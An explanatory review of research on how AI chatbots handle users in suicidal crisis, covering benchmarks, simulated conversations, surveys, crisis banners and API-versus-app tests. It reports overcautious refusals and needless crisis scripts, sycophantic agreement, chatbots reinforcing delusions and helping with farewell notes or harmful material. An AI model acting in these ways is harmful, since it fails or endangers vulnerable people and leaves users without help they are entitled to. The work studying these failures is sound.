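The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the weakest, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%, mainly because it often did not recognize that the user was in crisis. Replies that clinicians wrote for the same conversations scored 98.7%, which shows that the criteria are achievable. But the clinicians had the criteria in front of them and the models did not, so the score doesn't show how clinicians would do without seeing the criteria. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 40.4%.

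The pass rates for separate parts of the reply are more informative than the totals.

| Part of the reply | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Contains nothing harmful | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognition | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Specific resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explains that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

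Models do well on criteria that require restraint but worse on those that require action. The last row, on disclaimers, matters less than it appears to, because disclaimers carry only about 5% of the total weight. They feature in nearly every list because the drafting model worked from seven fixed headings. De-escalation is the more serious weakness, because a person in acute distress needs some way to get through the next hour. The models also did no better as the danger grew, averaging between 70% and 72% whether the user was thinking about self-harm, planning it, acting on it or recovering afterwards.

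The weak scores might mean that most models can't write the missing parts, or that they have learned to prefer replies without them. To find out, Rein and colleagues showed each model its own reply alongside one that met a criterion its own had failed. The models could usually pick out the reply that met the criterion when they were given it, but they usually chose their own when asked only which reply was better. This pattern accounted for 85% of the lost weight, while cases where the model couldn't tell the two replies apart accounted for only 4%. Choosing between finished replies is easier than writing one, though. When the researchers gave a model back its own account of what was missing and asked it to try again, the new reply met the failed criterion about half the time.

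So most of the shortfall probably comes from the preferences developers train into models. It is harder to tell whether those preferences are wrong. When a model left out a resource, its written explanation defended the omission 39% of the time. Some of those defences may be sound, since a clinician might also withhold a crisis number from someone who is sad but not in danger. DistressBench measures agreement with the clinician who wrote the list, and Rein and colleagues do not settle whether the clinician or the model is right.

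The ranking has two other limits. First, longer replies score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The typical reply from Muse Spark 1.2 was 747 words long, compared with 320 across the models, and a statistical adjustment for length moves the model from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes words, but the benchmark cannot show whether someone in crisis would read such a long reply. Second, a high score is weak evidence that a clinician would approve of the whole reply. Replies that clinicians said they would send had met 67% of the criteria, compared with 58% for replies they would not send, and the clinicians barely agreed with one another about which replies they would send.

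### What the 35% figure means

Across all the runs, models met every criterion for recognising a crisis in 36,337 conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the model then missed at least one criterion about resources. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, cited the research in TIME as evidence that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". The title of Voss (2026), *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, misreports a share of conversations as a share of chatbots. Each of the 25 models failed to refer users to resources in some conversations, but not in all of them.

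In both headlines, a missed criterion also counts as a failure to help. Suppose Dana's chatbot had recognised the danger and urged her to ring her sister, but had left out the helpline the clinician wanted. Her conversation would count towards the 35.3%, even though she would have someone she could call.

Rein and colleagues checked how often this happens in a random sample of 200 of the 12,824 conversations. The chatbot offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. It offered no route in the remaining 5.5%. If the sample is representative, the chatbot offered no route in about 2% (5.5% of 35.3%) of the conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis. With a sample of 200, the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to a little over 3%.

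The rest of the gap is still a problem. In 8% of the sample, no route to help was adequate to the risk the user had expressed, for instance because an emergency called for more than advice to talk to someone. In 18%, the final reply offered no route to help, though an earlier reply often had. The scoring doesn't count earlier replies, but the user could still scroll up and find them.

The 2% also excludes the conversations, about a third, in which the model fell short on recognition. In some of those, the chatbot may have offered no help because it did not detect that the user needed any. DistressBench therefore supports a narrower claim than the headlines made: chatbots that recognise a crisis usually point users towards help, but the help is often generic or incomplete.

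### Help and harm in the same reply

DistressBench mostly tests how a chatbot answers someone who wants support. Suicidal users also ask chatbots to do things for them, and the results are worse when they do. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tested both kinds of conversation in an August 2026 evaluation. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Eight developers had released the models between May 2024 and July 2026. LLM judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

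Newer models did much better than GPT-4o and others of its generation. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user connect with other people. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could reach the older models only through a developer interface, so it could not measure how they had behaved inside the apps that most people used. (For current models, it found that the apps' crisis banners helped but that the apps were otherwise not generally safer.)

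The remaining failures mostly involved practical tasks. Recent models still wrote stories or role-played about suicide when the details suggested that users were writing about themselves. In a few cases, they helped with farewell notes and other preparations for death. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in Axios's *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) that models are poor at detecting the distress behind such requests and help with the task anyway.

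According to Axios, the study also found that chatbots increasingly include helpful and harmful content in the same reply. A chatbot may urge the user to seek support and then supply the material they asked for. This is some improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply it without expressing concern. But the user still gets the material, and anyone who scores replies by checking for a helpline number may mistake the reply for a safe one.

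A weighted checklist has the same weakness. In the invented list for Dana, a reply that did everything right but also included something dangerous would lose 15 of 90 points and score 83%, well above the median model in DistressBench. Harmful content needs a separate test, so that kindness elsewhere in the reply cannot offset it.

Writing about suicide is harder to judge than outright encouragement, and Transluce calls it a grey area. Novelists, bereaved people and people who have survived an attempt all write about suicide. A chatbot that refused all of them would do some harm and protect few people. It could instead ask in one sentence whether the story is about the user, which a novelist can easily answer. If the answer is yes, or the details are too close to a plan, it could withhold the writing.

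Transluce deliberately made its simulated users difficult, so its rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter these failures. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real conversations, which made the simulations more realistic but also made the evaluation partly dependent on companies whose products it tested. Transluce has published its transcripts, its judges' results and a template of the agreements it signed, so outsiders can check its work.

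Evidence from real users is less reassuring, though it mostly concerns people at higher risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 messages in which people caught up in delusional conversations with chatbots expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10% of cases, though this is only a handful of messages, from users whom chatbots had already served badly.

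Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 54% said that a chatbot had at least once normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. The figure was 67% among those who had actively thought about killing themselves in the past year. These harms are a much broader category than endorsing suicide, and the survey covered anything people remembered from any chatbot, so the results do not contradict Transluce's. Most participants found their conversations helpful, and those with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others.

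Companion chatbots can fail in a way that general-purpose models now mostly avoid. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a therapist character that recognised a simulated user's suicidal thoughts at one point but otherwise answered him with contempt and blame. In another case, Grok 4.3 replied warmly to a simulated widow but treated her wish to be dead as normal and showed no concern about it. Both conversations passed the study's check for recognition.

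### Which earlier findings newer models have overtaken

Two studies from 2025 still appear often in discussions of chatbots and suicide. Both tested products that companies have since replaced or updated.

Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, and clinicians rated the risk that someone might use each answer to attempt suicide. The researchers then put each question to three chatbots 100 times. 404 Media reported that the tests took place in October 2024 and used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of the chatbots directly answered any question rated very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those rated very low risk. Between those extremes, the answers did not follow the clinicians' ratings. Psychiatric News, in *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*, reported that ChatGPT directly answered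 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. Gemini tended to avoid the subject altogether and did not answer even very-low-risk questions about suicide statistics.

Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work on the purpose-built chatbot Ash, repeated the test with Ash and three later OpenAI models. The table gives the share of direct answers.

| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
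|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5 became less direct as the risk rose, which is the pattern McBain's team had hoped to find. The pattern disappeared again in GPT-5.1 and only partly returned in GPT-5.2. The problem at intermediate risk therefore persisted in models newer than those in the original study, although the GPT-5.6 models in DistressBench are newer still. Stamatis and colleagues also tested prompts seeking harmful content about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 12% of them, and the newer models did worse, at 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2.

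A direct answer can be appropriate, however. Ash gave the fewest direct answers at every risk level, but it also avoided 95% of the questions that clinicians considered almost free of risk. This may suit an app that people open when they are struggling. In a general-purpose chatbot, it would frustrate students, journalists and worried parents, and might lead them to think the subject is off limits.

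Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 chatbots (24 mental-health products and five general-purpose models) with messages from a simulated user whose suicide risk increased. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that the researchers rated no chatbot adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country.

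The bleakest part of this is out of date for general-purpose models. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, nearly every first reply named a specific resource, even from the low-cost models that free users get. The finding about mental-health apps is harder to update, because neither Nepal's team nor Scale AI tested such apps, and the reassuring audit of Ash covers only one. The newer studies also don't show whether chatbots have stopped giving people the wrong country's number. DistressBench's criteria assume that the user is in the United States. In one of Nepal's conversations, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for the United States and Britain and a website for finding help elsewhere. That is a sensible answer when a chatbot doesn't know where the user is, and it could have helped Dana.

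### Needless crisis scripts

A chatbot can also respond to danger that isn't there, or answer real danger with so much standard text that the person stops talking. Someone who mentions an attempt from ten years ago may want to discuss what helped them recover. If the chatbot gives them a crisis number and tells them to contact emergency services, its response overstates the risk and ends a useful conversation. Most flags are false alarms, so a chatbot that shows a crisis script at every flag will show it mostly to people who don't need it.

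These people, and some who are in danger, may learn to keep such thoughts to themselves, as many already have reason to do. A fifth of the participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One looked after a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to take over if she was admitted to hospital. If a chatbot responds to her first mention of suicidal thoughts by telling her to call emergency services, it confirms the fear that led her to use it.

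The same survey is the best evidence on how people want a chatbot to respond. Participants ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. They most preferred the reply that acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources, ranking it above showing the resources immediately. They were divided on connecting the user to a human straight away, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Participants who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that led with resources or a handoff to a human over replies that kept the conversation going. This preference was weaker among those who had had such thoughts, and almost absent among those with at least two markers of high risk.

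The people crisis scripts are meant for want them less than others do, but don't reject them. Participants did dislike generic or repetitive text. Four-fifths had received it, and 64% of those said a chatbot should not reply that way. People who received more of it also reported worse outcomes after their conversations, such as stronger urges to harm themselves. The survey can't show whether the text caused these outcomes, since people in worse distress may trigger more standard replies.

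There is also little evidence that the scripts achieve their purpose. Participants whose chatbots more often suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards, though the estimate is imprecise and consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. In the smaller survey by Ajmani and colleagues, of 53 people who had used AI during a mental-health crisis, more than half had never tried a helpline and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. Helplines do reduce immediate risk for people who call them, so a chatbot should still offer the number, but repeating it would probably change nothing for most of these users.

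None of these studies compared what people went on to disclose with and without a script, so it remains unproven that scripts silence anyone. Omitting a needed script may also do more harm than giving a needless one, which would justify giving the script to everyone if it were the only option. But a direct question burdens the user less and gives the chatbot the information it needs to decide whether to use the script. Ash's separate crisis banner also reduces the conflict, as Stamatis and colleagues point out, because the model can keep talking about an old attempt without reciting resources. They add that it is misleading to judge safety by whether a reply contains hotline text.

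When a user turns down a referral, chatbots rarely ask why. Nepal and colleagues had their simulated user decline help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help after almost every refusal, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the first, though it kept asking about the user's safety. Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged the user to get help included a question about what was stopping them. A user who says they would never ring a helpline may be afraid that someone will send the police, or may have rung once before and waited an hour. A chatbot needs to ask about these concerns before it can address them.

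## What changes over a long conversation

Dana revealed her situation in pieces, mentioning her job and her sister before she asked about the dog. Many people disclose suicidal thoughts gradually. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists shame, uncertainty and fear of intervention among the reasons, and adds that some people are testing whether the listener is safe to trust. Most chatbot tests are too short for much gradual disclosure. Even the longer conversations in DistressBench nearly always contain just three messages from the user.

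### Why gradual disclosure is hard to handle

A system may miss the risk because each message looks harmless by itself, and any one of Dana's remarks could come from someone in no danger. Evidence from real use supports this explanation. Ash's classifier, for example, missed one user's private code. But the explanation applies mainly to classifiers, because the model that writes the replies normally receives the whole conversation.

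A model may not use all of a conversation even when it receives the whole thing. An earlier message may influence a reply less after a lot of text has followed it, and some products may rearrange or shorten old messages before the model receives them. Dana's remark about her sister might have little effect on a reply after fifty messages about the dog. Liu and colleagues think this could contribute to missed suicide risk, but it remains conjecture because they could not observe how the chatbots processed old messages.

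A chatbot may also keep to the tone it has set, because its own earlier replies are part of the text it continues. Anthropic tested this with real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other struggles, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. It had newer models take over partway through. The share of appropriate responses was 91% for Claude Opus 4.5, 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and only 36% for Opus 4.1, the oldest of the three. Some models struggle to change course, but the Opus 4.5 result suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem. Anthropic did not run the same conversations with better earlier replies, so the test can't show how many failures came from the bad start and how many from the difficulty of the conversation.

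The last explanation is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If Dana answered a question about suicide by saying she was only tired, an agreeable chatbot might accept this and return to the advertisement. When Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, its models corrected course much less often (10% of the time for Opus 4.5, 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5). Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back, which users can find excessive. The test used a broad mix of conversations that Anthropic had not selected for bad replies, so the percentages are weak evidence about suicide risk. Trying to preserve rapport could plausibly make chatbots miss that risk, but this test did not examine it.

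### The same messages in three formats

In July and August 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao (made by the Chinese company ByteDance). They wrote 12 sequences of five user messages. Eight portrayed rising suicide risk, four openly and four through hints, denials and contradictions. Each of the eight began with general distress, gave the first meaningful sign of suicide risk in the third message and reached an emergency in the fifth. The other four were controls with a user who was severely distressed but not suicidal.

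Each chatbot received every sequence in three formats. In the first, it received each message alone in a new conversation. In the second, it received all the messages so far in a single prompt and was told to consider all of them. The third was an ordinary conversation, in which the chatbot replied to each message before receiving the next. With eight risk sequences and three chatbots, each format had 24 cases.

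Three experts decided beforehand how urgent the advice had to be at each point and the latest message by which the chatbot had to direct the user to suitable help. The raters did not know which chatbot had written a reply.

| Outcome | Message alone | All messages in one prompt | Natural conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable help in time | 10 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Suitable help by the third message | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
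| Suitable help by the fifth message | 15 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Replies that recognised suicide risk | 65% | 85% | 71% |
| Replies that asked directly about safety | 48% | 73% | 56% |
| Under-triage (advice less urgent than needed) | 39% | 18% | 33% |

In natural conversations, where the chatbots had all the user's earlier messages, they acted in time in only two more cases than when they had none, a difference that could easily be chance. In 11 of the 24 conversations, the chatbot never gave suitable help, even after the fifth message. A reply could offer some help and still fail, for example by recommending a therapist when the case called for emergency help.

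The chatbots' advice also sometimes became less urgent as the danger grew, in 12 of 96 steps from one message to the next. Tests that score only the last reply, such as DistressBench, cannot detect these drops in urgency or delays in offering help.

The effect of natural conversation differed greatly between chatbots. Compared with the single prompt, Doubao lost seven of its eight cases and Gemini lost three, while ChatGPT gained one. Doubao therefore accounts for most of the overall drop from 21 cases to 12. Eight cases per chatbot are too few to measure Gemini's loss precisely or to draw any conclusion from ChatGPT's gain. Still, the results give no reason to think that every chatbot handles natural conversation worse.

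They also don't show what caused the drop. The chatbots' own earlier replies may have contributed, since the single prompt left them out. But that prompt also put all the disclosures side by side, started a fresh conversation and told the chatbot to consider everything. The instruction alone might explain the better result. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for instance by adding the same instruction to an ordinary conversation.

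The scripted messages also complicate the results, because the simulated user kept to the script even when the chatbot asked about suicide. A real person might have said more after a kind question, or stopped writing after an alarming one. The main ratings left out crisis banners, so some users of these products would have received help that the figures do not include.

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers keep a running record of a user's important disclosures and have the system reassess the risk when new signs appear. If the single prompt helps because it puts the disclosures together, a running record could bring the same benefit to ordinary conversations. It might also cause more false alarms. In the control sequences, the chatbots wrongly identified suicide risk in 22% of replies to the single prompt, 18% in natural conversation and 12% when they received each message alone. These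 differences are uncertain because there were only four control sequences.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) ran 8,640 simulated conversations with four models, averaging about 18 exchanges each. They based the scenarios on 18 reported cases of harm involving suicide, psychosis and four other conditions. An LLM judge classified replies and rated 37% of them as making further harm more likely. But it rated each reply without the earlier conversation, so its ratings could not account for whether the model had ignored something the user disclosed ten messages before. The study shows that the models gave many poor replies to difficult simulated users, but not that the length of the conversations caused them.

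### What developers report

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short conversations than in long ones. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI suggested that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, but it did not publish a measurement of the decline.

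Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations. OpenAI based them on real-world scenarios and chose ones where failure was more likely, which makes the figure more impressive. But the announcement did not give the number or length of the conversations, and its chart covers users who asked how to hurt themselves. A chatbot could do well on such requests by always refusing and still miss the risk in a conversation like Dana's, where the user asks for nothing dangerous.

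OpenAI has since changed its tests. In November 2025, it described them as typically very long conversations that already contained bad replies from past models, much like Anthropic's test of changing course. OpenAI announced new tests in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). These simulate extended conversations in which the simulated user now reacts to what the chatbot writes, and the score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies.

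Three OpenAI system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, give results for self-harm. OpenAI published the first, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), in May and the second with GPT-5.6 in July. The third, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers the versions released in August.

| System card | Model | Compliant messages |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% |
| May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% |
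| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% |
| July | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 97.7% |
| July | GPT-5.5 | 86.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6% |
| August | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 96.7% |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 90.1% |

Newer models are not reliably better on this test. The drop in August was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It said it would investigate the discrepancy. Scores from different cards are not comparable, since GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% in May and 81.6% in August. None of these scores can be compared with the earlier 95% either, which came from a different test.

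Scoring each message separately can also make a long conversation look safer than it is. Suppose each conversation contained ten replies and 90.1% of all replies complied. If failures occurred independently, only about 35% of conversations would have none. If the failures were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, that share would be about 90%. Failures probably cluster to some extent, because a model that has failed once may be more likely to fail again, so the true share would lie between these two figures.

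OpenAI makes these tests deliberately hard, and failures are much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) estimates that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the estimate by having the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations. Most of those conversations had nothing to do with mental health, so 0.02% is not the failure rate for people in distress. The estimate may not cover suicide at all, because OpenAI's other tests score self-harm separately from mental health.

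In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 56% of longer scenarios about suicide and self-harm. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 98.6% and 86%. The longer scenarios also vary in severity and test whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, so they differ from the single messages in more than length. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the model's instructions in its own app.

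### Separate conversations and months of use

Dana might have talked about her sister one evening and asked about the dog the next day, in a new conversation. If the chatbot kept nothing from the first evening, the question about the dog would seem harmless. In May 2026, OpenAI described its solution, called safety summaries. A model trained for the task writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The notes are separate from any general memory of the user's preferences.

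OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant in tests across several conversations. In long single conversations, the updates it announced at the same time improved safe responses by 50%. OpenAI didn't give starting rates, so if these are relative gains, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken note could affect later conversations in which the user never mentions suicide.

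OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes harder tests in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI ran them with and without a safeguard that combines signals from separate conversations, and reported significant gains on every set. These tests resemble Dana's case more closely than the 2025 tests did, though OpenAI both built the system and designed the tests.

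How long a chatbot should keep such notes is partly a clinical question. If they expired within days, it would lose evidence of chronic risk, such as a past suicide attempt, but if they lasted for years, it might treat a recovered user as if they were still in crisis. OpenAI says psychiatrists and psychologists advised it on how long earlier context should count, but its announcement did not specify a period.

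Much less is known about use over months, which is part of the allegations in several lawsuits. Liu and colleagues switched off persistent memory, so their results don't show what a chatbot does with what a user said last week. Over months, a user may grow attached to a chatbot and come to expect a particular kind of answer. A chatbot that remembers those months might adapt too closely to the user's view of things, but it might also detect a change that wouldn't show in one evening. Five scripted messages can't test either possibility. Even Anthropic's automated audits for sycophancy run for only dozens of exchanges, while someone who sends 20 messages every evening will send about 3,600 in six months.

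## Crisis banners, filters and the route of access

Training affects what a model writes. Companies also add separate software around the model that can block a message, send it to a different model or show a helpline beside the reply. This software is part of the product, so Dana might have its protection in one app but not in another that uses the same model.

### From the user's message to the screen

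Age-based settings take effect before a user types anything. A company can ask for or estimate a user's age and apply stricter rules to minors. OpenAI also offers parental controls, as Gizmodo noted. These settings don't necessarily make a chatbot better at noticing danger. The American nonprofit Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with simulated teenagers and found that all four missed clear signs of a mental-health crisis. According to a summary by Common Sense Media and Stanford Brainstorm Lab, the testers used teen accounts with protections active. The settings may still have prevented worse replies.

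After Dana sends a message, a classifier may score it for signs of risk. A filter is a rule for what the product does with that score. The product might block the message, add a warning to the model's instructions or do nothing.

Routing sends a flagged message to a different model from the one the user chose. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. Routing can't help with a message that the classifier misses. It would probably have missed Dana's request about the dog and left it with the ordinary model.

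The model that answers also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions the company places before the conversation. The prompt might tell the model to ask about safety or to avoid certain details. A second filter can then check the finished reply and replace it with a standard refusal. SonderMind (2026), a company with its own mental-health companion, warns that overcautious filters produce "door-slam" responses that interrupt harmless and helpful conversations. The empty replies from Claude Fable 5 in DistressBench may have come from a filter like this.

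The crisis banner appears with the reply, although the user's message may have triggered it. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and show support in real time. A company can also use a flag to trigger a message to a trusted contact.

These layers work best when they fail on different messages. Suppose a banner fails to appear for 20% of at-risk messages, and the model gives no helpline in 10% of its replies to them. If the two failures are independent, 2% of the messages get no helpline from either. If the model fails only on messages that the banner also misses, 10% get none. Indirect wording is hard for both classifiers and models, so the two kinds of failure probably overlap.

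### The banner in ChatGPT Health

The best-known test of a crisis banner used ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026 to give health advice to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it through its website two to four days later and published the study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

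The researchers wrote 60 vignettes, short first-person accounts of a medical problem. They made 16 variants of each by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the account included a misleading remark, such as a friend's assurance that the problem wasn't serious. This produced 960 responses. The study's most quoted finding is that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses about asthma and a complication of diabetes, not suicide.

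The researchers analyzed suicidal ideation separately, using seven scenarios, two from the original set and five new ones. Each scenario had two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added objective findings such as blood tests. The 14 resulting vignettes each had 16 variants, for a total of 224 responses. The researchers recorded whether ChatGPT Health showed its "Help is available" banner, which links to the 988 helpline.

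| Scenarios | Vignettes in which the banner appeared |
|---|---|
| Active ideation with a method in mind (three scenarios) | 1 of 6 |
| The other four scenarios | 3 of 8 |
| All seven | 4 of 14 |

The banner was absent from all 160 responses to ten of the vignettes. It was erratic across one pair of vignettes, in which a 27-year-old patient described weeks of suicidal thoughts and a method he had considered. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to this account, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal test results.

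Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted, because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for patients who had. Senior author Girish Nadkarni repeated this in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, and pointed out that someone who describes exactly how they would hurt themselves is usually in more immediate danger. But the counts are too small to establish an inversion. If the banner had appeared in one more of the six vignettes with a method, the rates would have been 33% and 38%. The study gives much stronger evidence that the banner was unreliable, since normal blood tests do not reduce the danger of suicidal thoughts.

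A possible explanation is that the classifier scored the whole message, and the test results made it look like an ordinary medical question. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product from outside, so they could not check this. The problem matters more in ChatGPT Health than elsewhere because users can connect their medical records, so a message about suicidal thoughts could easily arrive alongside laboratory results.

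The model recognised the 27-year-old's suicidal thoughts even when the banner was missing. In all 32 responses about him, ChatGPT Health advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. One reply to the version with test results explained that the results did not suggest a medical cause for his thoughts. But when the software that controlled the banner did not react, the patient got this advice without a banner giving him a number to call that night.

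### OpenAI's reply and a partial replication

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson added in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) that the product was designed for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. Only a limited number of people had access at the time, and OpenAI was still working on safety before a wider release. In the replies as the two outlets reported them, OpenAI neither explained the missing banners nor announced a fix.

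The objection is partly reasonable for triage, because a doctor would also ask questions before deciding how urgent a case is, but it is weaker for the banner. A patient who mentions suicidal thoughts and a method in a first message has already given enough reason to show a helpline. A later message might trigger the banner, but some users will stop after the first reply.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested a related criticism of the original study, which had required the chatbot to choose one of four lettered levels of urgency and barred it from asking questions. They ran the same 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in different formats. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models answered patient-style messages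 in their own words, and 21% when they had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

All the free-text answers scored as under-triage recommended same-day care, often with instructions to go to an emergency department if a symptom worsened or a test result was high. The scoring grouped this advice with seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore argue that the format strongly affects the measured under-triage rate. They also acknowledge that the models may have given different advice in different formats.

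This weakens the headline finding about emergencies but barely affects the banner result. The replication did not test banners, and it used models through a developer interface because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in the researchers' region. The original prompt's rigid format might have affected how often the banner appeared, but it is unlikely to explain the change from 16 out of 16 to none, since both versions of the case asked for an answer in that format.

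The banner result is almost a year old and comes from the product's first week. The Mount Sinai team said it planned to test later versions. If a separate classifier controls the banner, a better language model would not by itself fix it, so improvements in ChatGPT's replies since January are weak evidence that the banner has improved.

### The same questions through two routes

Researchers often test models through a developer interface because it is easier to automate. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that tests almost never use the chat interfaces in which people talk to these models. Testing the model alone may overstate the danger to people who use the company's own app, and testing the app may understate the danger of other products that use the model.

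Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They reused the 30 questions and five risk levels from the earlier study by Ryan McBain, who is also an author of this one. In March 2026, they put each question 100 times to each of five chatbots on their public websites and 100 times to each model through developer interfaces (APIs), collecting 30,000 responses. The API tests had no system prompt or added safety layer.

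A response counted as direct if it gave specific information or guidance related to the question. GPT-4o mini classified the responses, and its classifications matched those of human coders for 96.3% of a sample of 300. Overall, 77.4% of API responses were direct, compared with 62.2% of app responses. The difference was larger for high-risk questions, at 80.1% of API responses and 48.4% of app responses, and for very-high-risk questions, at 24.8% and 4.6%.

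These averages conceal very different results for individual companies. The table adds up the study's counts for each question by model.

| Model | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app | High risk, API | High risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16.7% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 85.2% |
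| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61.4% | 40.6% |

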